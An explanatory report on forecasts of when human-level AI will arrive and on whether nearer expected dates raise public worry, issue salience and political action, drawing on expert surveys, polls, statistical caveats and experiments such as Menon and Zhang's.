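# AI timelines and public concern: is the worry behind AI advocacy growing?

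## Expected dates, worry, priority and action

An AI timeline is an estimate of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a stated level of ability. People ask most about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though definitions differ. Many researchers, company leaders and forecasters now expect AGI sooner than they did a few years ago, and campaigners hope that this change will turn public unease into political pressure. If people come to expect human-level AI sooner, do they worry more, and do politicians then have to respond to that worry?

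A bookkeeper in Ohio could, without contradicting herself, expect AGI by 2030, tell a pollster that she is very concerned about AI, rank it tenth among political issues, well behind prices and health care, and never have written to a politician. A researcher who studies timelines would count her among the people with short ones, and a pollster would count her among the worried. But a campaign manager would see no reason to mention AI to her, and her congressman would not know about her concern.

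In what follows, concern means how worried about AI people say they are in surveys. Salience is how high an issue ranks among those that people call most important or that decide their vote. Mobilisation means acting with others for a political end, by joining a group, protesting, donating, lobbying, or voting on an issue. AI anxiety is distress about AI felt in daily life, and someone can tell a pollster that she is very concerned without feeling any.

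The campaigners' hope is then a chain that runs from an expected date to concern, from concern to salience, and from salience to mobilisation. It can break anywhere. The bookkeeper might look forward to 2030. She might dread it and still care more about her rent. The chain can also run backwards, since a campaign can create the worry that it then organises, and a single striking product can shift expected dates and worry in the same month without either having moved the other. (Psychologists have theories about when fear leads to action and when it leads to avoidance; experiments on AI are the place to test them.)

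Expected dates are also hard to link to worry because most of the dates come from experts and most of the worry comes from the public. For *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), researchers asked Swedes when, if ever, AI would lead to machines that do all types of jobs as well as humans. Most respondents did not expect it ever to happen, and 12% expected it within ten years. An expert's earlier date can alarm such people only if they hear of it and believe it.

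### Expected dates

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, runs the longest series of large expert surveys. It uses the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first survey, contrasts this high bar with an earlier survey's definition, which only required a machine to do most human professions as well as a typical person. Another term, transformative AI, means AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. A system might do this while still failing at many human tasks.

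The usual summary of such forecasts is a median, which can mean either the middle answer in a group or the year by which one forecaster gives the event a 50% chance. AI Impacts' headline year differs slightly from both. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, collected three pairs of a year and a probability from each respondent, fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's points, and averaged the curves. The headline year is the one in which the averaged curve crosses 50%. That year was 2047 for HLMI in the survey of late 2023.

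Two results from the same survey are reasons for caution about dates like 2047. First, the answers depended on the question format. Half the respondents received fixed probabilities and named the years, while the other half received fixed years and named the probabilities. The first group put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally. Second, they asked a separate group when machines would be able to do every *occupation*, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people, and the answer was 2116. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so a gap of about seventy years is hard to explain as a belief about the world. A large gap remained in the fourth round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Portfolio's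 *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, gives that round's dates as 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for all occupations.

I think the dates still have some value. Researchers can detect a change by asking a question the same way each time, even if the answers are decades too early or too late. But comparing dates from different surveys is a poor way to measure a trend.

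The Forecasting Research Institute puts the same questions to a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in it, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panellists first estimated the chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert said 80%. They then estimated the year, assuming that it happens, and the median expert said 2050. Headlines tend to leave out this condition. A forecaster who gave those two answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40% (0.8 × 0.5) and reach even odds some years later.

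Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus are a less controlled source. Volunteers enter probabilities and can revise them at any time, so the group's median can change within days of news. But the volunteers are self-selected, and the group may change from year to year.

### Worry, salience and action

Opinion polls supply most of the evidence on concern, and most of the good ones are American. The best-known question comes from Pew Research Center, a polling organisation in Washington. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), respondents could say that they were more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The question measures the balance between the two feelings, so our bookkeeper, who is very concerned but also very excited, would count as "equally" both, while a neighbour with a mild distaste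 for chatbots would count as more concerned than excited.

Psychologists measure AI anxiety with longer questionnaires. The psychiatric review *Artificial intelligence anxiety* describes it as fear and stress from too little understanding of AI, or too little control over it, and distinguishes it from technostress, the strain of using digital tools. On the AI Anxiety Scale, a common questionnaire, people rate 21 statements from 1 to 7. *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* lists the scale's four parts as learning to use AI, job replacement, "sociotechnical blindness" (one item is a fear of growing dependent) and unease at humanlike machines. The scale doesn't fully separate distress from opinion. One sample item is a fear that AI will replace *someone's* job, which a person could agree with without feeling distressed.

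Salience is harder to measure. Good Authority, a political science site, calls an issue salient when many people begin to attach greater importance to it, and notes that people may be more likely to vote on issues that matter to them personally. Pollsters usually measure salience by asking people to name the most important problem facing the country. Wlezien (2003) argued in *On the Salience of Political Issues* that the answers mix an issue's importance, which is the weight a voter gives it when judging politicians, with its problem status, which is how far conditions fall short of what the voter wants. He treated an "important problem" as the product of the two, and the most important problem as the issue with the largest product.

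Some invented scores show why this matters for AI. Suppose the bookkeeper gives AI an importance of 6 and a problem status of 5, which makes 30, and gives prices 8 and 9, which makes 72. If she comes to see AI as twice as bad a problem, its product rises to 60, but she still answers "prices", and a pollster who records only her top answer sees no change. If instead inflation ends and the problem score for prices drops to 3, their product falls to 24 and AI overtakes them at 30, even though her view of AI hasn't changed. Wlezien found this kind of dependence on conditions in American polls from 1973 to 2000, with more people naming the economy when it weakened. Changing "problem" to "issue" in the question doesn't fix this, since Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, found that the two wordings draw strikingly similar answers.

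Other changes of wording can greatly affect how many people name an issue. In September 2009, Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011, *Measuring Americans’ Issue Priorities*) split about 900 American adults at random into four groups. In the group that answered the traditional question, about the country today, 1% named global warming or the environment. The share was 7% when the question was about the world today and 14% when it was about the world in the future. It rose to 25%, more than for any other problem, when the question was about the most serious problem the world will face if nobody does anything to stop it. Most people who fear AGI also see it as a future problem for the whole world, so it might rank tenth on a list of today's national issues but high on a list of coming dangers. A candidate deciding what to talk about this autumn, however, would go by the list of today's issues.

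Researchers can measure mobilisation by counting members, signatures, donations, protests and votes. These actions take very different amounts of effort, since signing a petition takes seconds and lobbying can take a week, and organisations often report their own membership. A ballot records which candidate a voter chose but not why, so researchers still have to ask voters for their reasons. The totals can also grow without a change in average opinion if a few thousand people who were already worried find one another and organise.

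### When two surveys can show a change

In a repeated survey, researchers ask a new sample the same question at intervals. Two readings are comparable only if the wording, the population and the type of panel stay the same, and in practice at least one of these usually changes. In 2021 Pew introduced its concern question with a sentence about computer programs that learn human tasks, but it later dropped that sentence. Pew also interviewed this panel entirely online until mid-2024 and has since added some telephone interviews. YouGov's tracker of issue rankings, *Most important issues facing the US*, changed more sharply in June 2025. Before then, respondents rated each issue and then chose among those they had rated equally important. Since then, they have chosen from the full list at once. AI Impacts surveyed authors at two research venues in 2022 and at six in 2023, although Grace and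 colleagues found that this change had no notable effect on opinion.

The type of panel affects who answers a poll. For a probability panel, a polling organisation invites only people it has picked at random, for example from a list of addresses. For an opt-in panel, people volunteer, and the organisation weights their answers so that the sample resembles the population on traits such as age, sex and education. Weighting cannot fix differences that nobody measured. People who volunteer for online surveys may be more comfortable with technology than others of the same age and education, which could skew a poll about AI. Expert surveys have a similar problem. For its fourth round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and had a 10% response rate. Portfolio notes that staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from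 which AI Impacts drew its list.

Even a perfect random sample differs from the population by luck. The margin of error is the range within which sampling chance alone is likely to move a figure. For a share *p* in a simple random sample of *n* people, at the customary 95% confidence level, it is:

margin = 1.96 × √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

If a pollster repeated the survey a hundred times, about 95 of the results would fall within that distance of the true value. The margin is widest when *p* is 50%, where it is 3.1 percentage points for a sample of 1,000. Weighting widens the margin by increasing variability, and statisticians call this increase the design effect. In an example from Langer Research's *MoE Machine*, an online calculator, a design effect of 1.5 makes a sample of 1,000 only as precise as an unweighted one of 667 and widens the margin to 3.8 points. For Pew's 3,488 respondents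 in June 2026, the simple formula gives 1.7 points, and Pew reports 1.8.

A change between two surveys carries the luck of both. With margins *M*₁ and *M*₂, the margin on the difference is:

margin on the difference = √( *M*₁² + *M*₂² )

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Comparing American Community Survey (ACS) Estimates Using Margins of Error* tests the difference between two estimates by dividing it by the square root of the sum of their squared margins of error. If the result is above 1, chance is an unlikely explanation. Two polls with margins of 3 points must therefore differ by more than 4.2 points, and two with margins of 1.8 must differ by more than 2.5. Pew's "more concerned than excited" share rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025 and 52% in 2026. The increase since 2021 is well above the 2.5-point threshold, but the increase since 2025 is below it if those two surveys had similar margins.

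Changes among smaller groups must be much larger to be statistically significant. A subgroup of 160 people has a margin of error of about 8 points, according to Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error*, so two readings of such a group have to differ by more than 11 points. But several small moves in the same direction can be good evidence of a trend even when no single move is significant.

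All of this arithmetic assumes random selection. Langer Research states that a margin of sampling error requires a probability-based sample, and PBS's *Your guide to understanding polls* warns that self-selected samples may not resemble the population. The margin also excludes errors caused by badly worded questions or by people who never answer, so it is best read as the least uncertainty a poll can have. Courtney Kennedy, then Pew's director of survey research, called the margin of error a "fatally flawed metric" in Undark's *In Fallout Over Polls, ‘Margin of Error’ Gets New Scrutiny* (2020).

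### Which worry?

So far this report has used "concern about AI" to cover several different worries, including job losses, fake videos, data centres that push up electricity bills, and extinction. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) asked Americans about eight separate items, among them a robot that recommends a cancer treatment, a threat to one's own job, and AI-generated calls that trick people out of their credit card numbers. People who worried about one item tended to worry about the rest, enough for the paper to combine the answers into one scale (its reliability score was 0.87, where 1 is the maximum). That is a fair argument for asking a single question about concern, but it doesn't show that the worries have the same cause or would respond to the same news.

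Experts also differ in which AI risks worry them most. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) describes a study in which researchers at MIT and elsewhere presented 272 experts with 24 kinds of AI risk. When the experts named their top three, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of the lists.

Only some of these worries depend on when human-level AI arrives. Worry about misinformation doesn't, because existing systems already produce it. Worry about electricity bills doesn't either, except to the extent that companies build more data centres because they expect AGI soon. Worry about jobs partly does. A bookkeeper can lose her job to a program that only does bookkeeping, but ending nearly all paid work would require something like HLMI. Pew's separate question about jobs covers the next twenty years without a stated level of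 AI ability, so a respondent who answers "fewer jobs" could be thinking of either kind of job loss.

Extinction risk, the chance that AI causes the death of all or nearly all people, is the concern most closely tied to AI timelines, because most accounts of it involve systems far more capable than today's. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts how much they agreed that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about". P(doom) is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. Someone who thinks AGI is too far away to worry about has a reason to start worrying when its expected date moves closer. Measures of the risk itself vary. AI Impacts asks for a percentage, and its general question covers permanent and severe loss of human power as well as extinction. Public First polled 2,064 American adults online for Politico in September 2026, using grades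 such as "moderate" and "significant", according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). There is no agreed way to convert those grades into percentages.

People can take political action on AI without expecting AGI soon. Any count of such action should include a resident who protests against a data centre because her power bill has doubled, even though she may well think that AGI will never come.

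## To the end of 2023: nearer dates and the first alarm

People have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, and the predicted date has tended to stay about two decades away. *How We're Predicting AI, or Failing To* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, examined 95 dated predictions. More than a third put AI 15 to 25 years after the time of writing, and experts were about as likely as non-experts to make such a prediction.

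Someone who says in 1970 that AI is twenty years away, and says the same in 1990, has moved the predicted date from 1990 to 2010. A short predicted wait is therefore weak evidence that people now expect AI sooner than they used to. Better evidence is a predicted date that moves earlier, say from 2060 to 2050.

Newspapers give some idea of the public mood in the decades before pollsters asked much about AI. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2017) searched more than three million New York Times articles from 1986 to 2016 and extracted over 8,000 paragraphs that mention AI or robots. They paid three online workers to rate each paragraph's optimism and mark any hopes and fears it expressed from a list. Coverage shrank after 1987, when the field went into a slump, reached its lowest point in 1995, and rose steeply from late 2009. Optimistic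 articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period.

The fears changed, though. Complaints that AI was making too little progress were more common in the early years. The share of AI articles expressing a fear of losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and the 2010s. That finding rests on only 231 mentions in thirty years, and Fast and Horvitz counted a paragraph even if only one of the three workers had marked it. When they checked that rule on another fear, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the marked paragraphs didn't express it. One newspaper's reporters are also a poor sample of the public. Still, journalists were writing about loss of control while researchers in AI Impacts' first survey, in 2016, put HLMI as far away as 2061.

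### What Americans expected in 2018

The American public expected human-level AI much sooner than the researchers did. In June 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults through YouGov for the Center for the Governance of AI, a research group then based at Oxford. They defined high-level machine intelligence as machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human, and asked how likely it was by certain dates. *High-level machine intelligence*, the chapter on these forecasts published in 2019, reports that the median respondent gave it a 54% chance by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. When Zhang and Dafoe combined the answers using AI Impacts' method, the forecast reached a 50% chance in 2026, thirty-five years before the researchers' date.

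Some of that gap could come from the definitions, because AI Impacts had asked researchers about *every* task. Zhang and Dafoe doubted that this explained much. They cited a 2017 pilot survey of Americans recruited online, whose median estimate was a 44% chance of human-level AI within ten years. But the pilot only required computers to do as well as an average person, an even lower bar, so it doesn't show how the public would have answered the researchers' question.

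A better reason to distrust the 2026 estimate is that respondents gave high odds to nearly everything. At the start of the survey, each person considered five of 15 global risks, defined as events that would significantly harm at least a tenth of the world's population, and estimated the chance of each happening within ten years. The average answers ran from 45% to 69%, which would mean about eight such disasters in a decade. Zhang and Dafoe suspected that people had favored the middle of the answer scale. The same tendency may have influenced the 54% for machine intelligence.

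Another experiment by Zhang and Dafoe suggests that people paid little attention to dates. They asked respondents whether automation and AI would create or destroy more jobs, randomly giving them a horizon of 10, 20 or 50 years, or none. The average answers for the three horizons were statistically indistinguishable. The Swedish survey is another reason for caution, since most people chose "never" when they had the option. People may not have a date in mind until a pollster asks for one, and the form of the question then strongly affects their answer.

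AI ranked near the bottom of the list of global risks. The averages below are from the appendix published by the Center for the Governance of AI. On the impact scale, 2 is "moderate" and 3 is "severe".

| Global risk | Average likelihood within ten years | Average impact (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural disasters | 69% | 2.87 |
| Cyber attacks | 68% | 2.85 |
| Extreme weather | 65% | 2.73 |
| Failure to address climate change | 56% | 2.25 |
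| Weapons of mass destruction | 49% | 3.04 |
| Harmful consequences of synthetic biology | 45% | 2.33 |
| Harmful consequences of AI | 45% | 2.29 |

AI tied for last in likelihood, and only the failure to address climate change scored lower on impact. The Center for the Governance of AI's *General attitudes toward AI* offers two possible explanations. The average American may not have considered AI a serious global risk, or Americans may have feared advanced AI in the long run but expected the harm to come after 2028, even if the technology arrived sooner. In support of the second explanation, 12% of respondents thought high-level machine intelligence would be extremely bad, possibly to the point of human extinction, and another 22% thought it would be bad on balance.

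The numbers are hard to reconcile on either reading. If only high-level machines could do such harm, a 45% chance of harm and a 54% chance that the machines are built would imply about an 83% chance that they cause global harm once built (0.45 ÷ 0.54). Yet only 34% of respondents expected them to be harmful at all. More likely, people answered each question separately, from a rough sense that clever machines were coming and that other things were worse.

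This counts against the campaigners' hope. In 2018 the public already gave an earlier date, 2026, than almost any expert, yet it ranked AI among the lowest of its global concerns. News that experts had moved their date to the 2040s could hardly shorten the public's timeline. The AI problems that respondents took seriously did not require advanced machines. Of the 13 that Zhang and Dafoe asked about, surveillance, data privacy, fake content online and cyber attacks scored highest for likelihood and importance combined, and the failure of critical AI systems scored lowest.

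### Thirteen years in one survey

The researchers surveyed by AI Impacts barely changed their forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) between 2016 and 2022, moving it from 2061 to 2060. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, the following March, and Google, Microsoft and Anthropic released chatbots of their own. When Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in autumn 2023, the forecast moved to 2047, which shortened the expected wait, counted from 2023, from 37 years to 24.

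The researchers really had changed their answers between 2022 and 2023. The wider range of venues in 2023 doesn't explain the change, and neither does the question format, although the format had a large effect on the answers. AI Impacts used both formats in both years, and even the format that produces later dates gave a wait of 34 years in 2023, compared with 37 years for the two formats combined in 2022. The forecast date for automating every occupation also moved closer, from 2164 to 2116.

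Researchers changed their forecasts less for specific tasks. Both surveys included the same 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. The expected date moved closer for 21 of them and further away for 11, and the average change was one year. Researchers expected most of the tasks within a decade anyway, so the dates had little room to move. Even so, the general forecast moved thirteen years while the task forecasts moved so little that the shift looks more like a new feeling about the field as a whole than a detailed recalculation.

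Other differences among the respondents were nearly as large as the year's change. Those who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than the rest. And the gap of about seventy years between "all tasks" and "all occupations" may come partly from what respondents read just before they answered. Those who received the occupations question first had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about difficult cases one by one could well push a forecast back. (The jobs they most often named as the last to go were in computing and mathematics.)

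As their dates came closer, the researchers apparently did not come to think that an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was more likely. The median respondent gave it a 5% chance in both 2022 and 2023. Respondents could still reasonably have become more alarmed, because the same chance is more urgent if it is 24 years away instead of 37. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, and respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better. More than half said that at least substantial concern was warranted about false information, authoritarian control and worsening inequality, all of which could get worse without HLMI.

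### Three people who changed their dates

Surveys report averages, and respondents rarely explain their answers. A few prominent people explained their views in public, although each had a different kind of AI in mind.

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, brought forward her forecast for transformative AI before ChatGPT was released. In 2020 she had estimated how much computing it would take to train such a system, by comparison with the human brain and with evolution, and when someone would be able to pay for it. Her median date was about 2050, which she moved to about 2040 in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (August 2022). Her main reason was that she now required less of a transformative system. She reasoned that an AI able to automate AI research would soon lead to everything else, and that such research is largely programming, which offers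 plentiful data and quick feedback. Progress in some areas had also been faster than she expected.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, told the New York Times in May 2023 that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. That month he wrote on Twitter that he now predicted 5 to 20 years, without much confidence. He had just left Google so that he could talk freely about the dangers of AI. Hinton had long assumed that making computer models more like brains would improve them. By 2023 he suspected that they might already learn in a better way than brains do, because thousands of copies of one model can each learn something different and immediately share it with the others, which people cannot do.

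Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, told a US Senate committee in July 2023 that human-level AI had once seemed decades or even centuries away but could now come within a few years or decades. In his June 2023 essay *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he gave a 95% interval of 5 to 20 years for superhuman AI. ChatGPT and its successor had surprised him with their command of language. He thought they still lacked deliberate, step-by-step reasoning, but that this gap might close soon.

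Hinton and Bengio are the clearest examples of the sequence campaigners hope for. Both came to expect advanced AI sooner, grew more worried and then acted. But both had spent their careers on the technology and could judge for themselves what had changed, while most voters would have to rely on someone else's judgment.

Other forecasters moved in the same direction. By December 2023, volunteers on Metaculus expected AGI in August 2032, according to the Sentience Institute, an American research group. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted under human direction, argues that such agreement across independent methods strengthens the case for nearer dates. But the methods are less independent than the review suggests, because survey respondents, Metaculus volunteers and Hinton had all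 just seen the same chatbots. Sarma and colleagues also concede that few of these forecasts can be checked yet, so nobody knows how well any of the methods work.

The change in 2023 was ambiguous by Armstrong and Sotala's standard. A wait of 24 years falls within their 15-to-25-year band, as does the later part of Hinton's range, so a sceptic could say that the experts were only following the old habit of predicting AI that far ahead. But that habit would have moved AI Impacts' calendar date later as the years passed, and the date moved earlier in each of its two later surveys.

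### Two open letters and a protest group

The first public alarm came within months of ChatGPT's release. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Bengio and Elon Musk signed it, but none of the leading laboratories paused. The Sentience Institute counts more than 33,700 signatories and calls them experts, although members of the public could sign too. Within days Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about AI for two decades, objected that the letter understated the problem. He expected a sufficiently powerful AI built under current conditions to kill everyone.

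In May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Their signatures made it much harder to dismiss extinction as a fringe concern. The statement did not commit them to any particular policy, which is presumably one reason people who disagreed about policy could all sign it.

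Neither text contained a date for AGI. The pause letter based its argument on what existing systems could already do and on the speed of the race to build better ones. A reader could fully agree with it whether they expected human-level AI in 2035 or in 2080.

Also in May 2023, Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, put his job on hold and founded PauseAI. The group held its first protest that month, a tiny one outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels.

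### How worried was the public?

Polls from the spring of 2023 show wide support for the letter's proposal and little everyday worry. In April, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with ties to the effective altruism movement, polled 2,444 American adults recruited through Prolific, an online platform where people take surveys for money. Using multilevel regression and poststratification, its analysts estimated how answers varied with traits such as age, education, income, party and state, then predicted the answers of a population with the same mix of traits as the country.

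The poll separated questions that other pollsters had run together. YouGov had just asked Americans how concerned they were that AI might end the human race, and Rethink Priorities pointed out that a person might answer by how likely she thought it, how bad it would be, or how anxious it made her. So it asked about likelihood and anxiety separately:

- In their daily lives, 72% worried about the negative effects of AI only a little or not at all, and fewer than 10% worried a lot or more.
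- Extinction caused by AI seemed at least moderately likely to 9% within ten years, and to 22% within fifty.
- When asked to pick the single most likely cause of human extinction, 4% chose AI. Nuclear war had 42%, and climate change, an asteroid impact and a pandemic also came ahead of AI.
- A pause on some AI research had the support of 51%, with 25% opposed.

The question about daily worry measures something closer to AI anxiety than to concern, and reported worry was low in the same spring as the open letters. People still backed a pause by two to one. Expressing that support in a survey required nothing of them, and Rethink Priorities itself worried that it might be collecting "pseudo-opinions" on a subject new to most respondents.

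Rethink Priorities also looked at which beliefs went with daily worry, after allowing for age, party and other traits. The expectation that AI would do more harm than good had the strongest link. The belief that AI would cause extinction within fifty years had a weaker one, and the belief that it would become more intelligent than people had the weakest and did little to predict worry. Job losses may be easier to picture than extinction, or the question about harm and good may have captured every worry at once, which would automatically give it the strongest link.

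Older people and women were more doubtful than younger people and men that AI would overtake human intelligence, yet they were also the most supportive of a pause. This also suggests that expectation wasn't the main source of support for slowing AI down, since those groups should otherwise have been the least supportive. However, the question gave no date, and a comparison of groups can't show how individuals reason.

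Rethink Priorities may have underestimated the worry. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, put the same questions to 1,510 people from Prolific and 1,099 from other panels that matched the census more closely. The Prolific group saw AI as less of a threat, and 57% of it supported a ban on developing sentient AI, compared with 66% of the other group. Differences in age, income, politics and experience with AI did not account for the gap, so Rethink Priorities' adjustment probably wouldn't have removed it. The comparison dates from late 2024, and the gap may have been different in 2023. But even with nine points added to the 4% who picked AI as the most likely cause of extinction, nuclear war would still have been far ahead.

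### Before and after ChatGPT

Showing a change takes repeated polls, and the Sentience Institute's Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey (AIMS) is one of the few that began before ChatGPT. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) reports on one wave in 2021 and two in 2023, with 3,500 American respondents in all. AIMS mostly concerns machines that might have feelings, but it also covers perceived threat and AI policy.

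Sentience Institute's *Public opinion on AI safety* reports that between 2021 and 2023, Americans came to expect more harm from AI and to expect sentient AI sooner, with a median wait of five years by 2023. The campaigners' chain predicts that both would change together, but ChatGPT could also have changed both at once, and two data points can't separate these explanations. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI also rose, from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023.

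AIMS asked about AGI only in 2023, so it has no earlier figure. The median estimate was two years for AGI and five years for both "human-level" AI and superintelligence. The Sentience Institute deliberately left the terms undefined, and the order of the answers suggests that many people took "general" to mean something less than human. The AGI estimate of 2025 is close to the 2026 that Zhang and Dafoe had found five years earlier, but the questions were too different for the two figures to show that nothing had changed.

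In the 2023 AIMS survey, 49% of respondents said AI development was too fast, 30% said its pace was fine and 2.5% said it was too slow. More supported specific measures, with 71% in favour of regulation to slow AI down and 69% in favour of a six-month pause. But when the survey asked about opposition to such regulation, 37% said they opposed it. Support and opposition add up to 108%, so some respondents were probably agreeing with whatever they read.

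The 69% support for a pause is also well above Rethink Priorities' 51%, but much of the difference may come from how the percentages were calculated. Percentages in AIMS reports usually cover only people who expressed an opinion, while Rethink Priorities included neutral and undecided people in its total. Among Rethink Priorities' respondents who took a side, 67% supported the pause (51 ÷ 76).

AIMS has had one later wave, in November and December 2024, which Pauketat and colleagues published in February 2026. Support for a ban on sentient AI was 58% in 2021, 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. With samples of this size, a difference between two waves must be about four points to stand out from chance, so each step is borderline, but the eight-point rise over the whole period does stand out. That calculation assumes random samples, whereas AIMS draws on commercial panels. Pauketat and colleagues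 also urge caution about the trends.

Politicians' views also shifted, at least at the local level. Researchers surveyed local officials across the United States in 2022 and again in 2023. Democrats supported government regulation of AI more strongly and consistently, but Republicans shifted more, towards majority support. Many officials also felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI.

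## Does a nearer date make people worry or act? Experiments since 2024

An experiment can test whether a nearer date for human-level AI makes people more worried. Researchers randomly assign people to be told that human-level AI is either two years or decades away, then ask everyone the same questions. If the two groups' answers differ by more than chance allows, the date is the likely reason. Surveys of Americans from before and after ChatGPT can't show this, because the chatbot could have changed both the predicted dates and the worry.

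Only one published experiment on AI appears to have varied the date. Others varied what people read about the danger but not the date, and a few tested whether people would act as well as worry.

### Why a nearer threat might move people

The simplest hypothesis is that a nearer date worries people more because near events feel more real. Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope argued in 1998 that people judge plans for the distant future mostly by how desirable they are, and plans for the near future more by how feasible they are. Psychologists developed this into construal level theory, which holds that people picture distant events in abstract terms and near ones in concrete detail. A bookkeeper who hears that AI will do all bookkeeping by 2060 may think vaguely of technological change, but if the date is 2028, she may think of her mortgage. On this account, her worry should grow steadily as the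 date gets closer.

The evidence for the theory, which is the usual explanation for why near dangers might frighten people more, has become much weaker. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues led a repeat of the 1998 experiment with 2,941 people, within a larger project covering 27 countries and regions. *Effects of psychological distance on mental abstraction* reports a difference of 0.08 standard deviations in how abstractly people thought about distant and near events, compared with 0.92 in the original. If one person thinks about a distant event and another about a near one, the first would think more abstractly about 74% of the time under the original result, but only 52% under the new one. The project measured abstract thinking and not fear, so near dangers may still frighten people more.

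Even if the theory is right, it might not help campaigners. A bookkeeper who starts to think about feasibility may remember that her employer still mails paper invoices, and decide that the predicted date of 2028 is not believable.

A second account comes from research on fear appeals. In her extended parallel process model (1992), Kim Witte proposed that people who notice a serious threat to themselves then judge whether anything works against it and whether they could do it. If they believe both, they deal with the danger; otherwise they deal with their fear, by denying the threat or avoiding the subject. A nearer date for AGI makes the threat more pressing but leaves less time to act on it. A very near date could therefore produce resignation, because someone who expects AGI in eighteen months may doubt that any legislature could act in time. The model is hard to test with a question about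 worry alone, because resigned people might report a lot of worry or might have talked themselves out of it. A researcher would also have to ask what they think they can do.

Martijn van Zomeren, Tom Postmes and Russell Spears (2008) studied why people join protests and other collective action. Their model has three causes: a sense that someone has treated one's group unjustly, a belief that the group can change things, and identification with the group, which also strengthens the other two. A date is not one of these causes, and "AGI by 2028" identifies neither someone to blame nor a group to join. "Three companies plan to replace you by 2028 and didn't ask" conveys more injustice, but it would do so about as well without the year. If this model is right, a nearer date will not mobilise people unless it comes with a grievance and a group that could plausibly win.

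All three accounts are older than the present argument about AI, so their predictions about AGI dates are extrapolations.

### The experiment that varied the date

Baobao Zhang, who had run the 2018 survey of Americans' expectations with Allan Dafoe, studied the subject again in March 2024 with Anil Menon, a political scientist at the University of California, Merced. Their study appeared in the *Journal of Politics*, and its abstract is in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). Menon and Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to a control group, which saw no forecast, or to one of three groups that read a forecast of job losses from transformative AI in 2026, 2030 or 2060. Each forecast described experts who predicted that machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many occupations, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses.

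Respondents then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, and said how sure they were. They also rated their worry about job loss and gave their views on policies including limits on automation, money for retraining, and a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone).

Reading a forecast raised concern about technological unemployment when Menon and Zhang pooled the three forecast groups and compared them with the control group. But shorter timelines did not generally increase concern, and neither the individual dates nor the pooled forecasts changed support for the policies. The policy result fits Zhang's 2022 conference paper, subtitled "Threat of Automation Does Not Change Policy Preferences".

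UC Merced's press release, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), says near the top that shorter timelines made respondents slightly more anxious about losing their jobs. Further down, however, it says that people who read about an imminent breakthrough were not significantly more alarmed than people who read about a distant one, which agrees with the abstract. The earlier sentence most likely mistakes the modest effect of reading any forecast for an effect of reading a nearer one. Neither the abstract nor the release gives the size of the forecast effect.

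### Why would 2060 worry people most?

According to the same press release, the 2060 forecast was the only one that significantly raised worry about job loss. Construal level theory predicts the opposite. Menon and Zhang suggest that 2060 may have seemed more believable than claims of imminent disruption.

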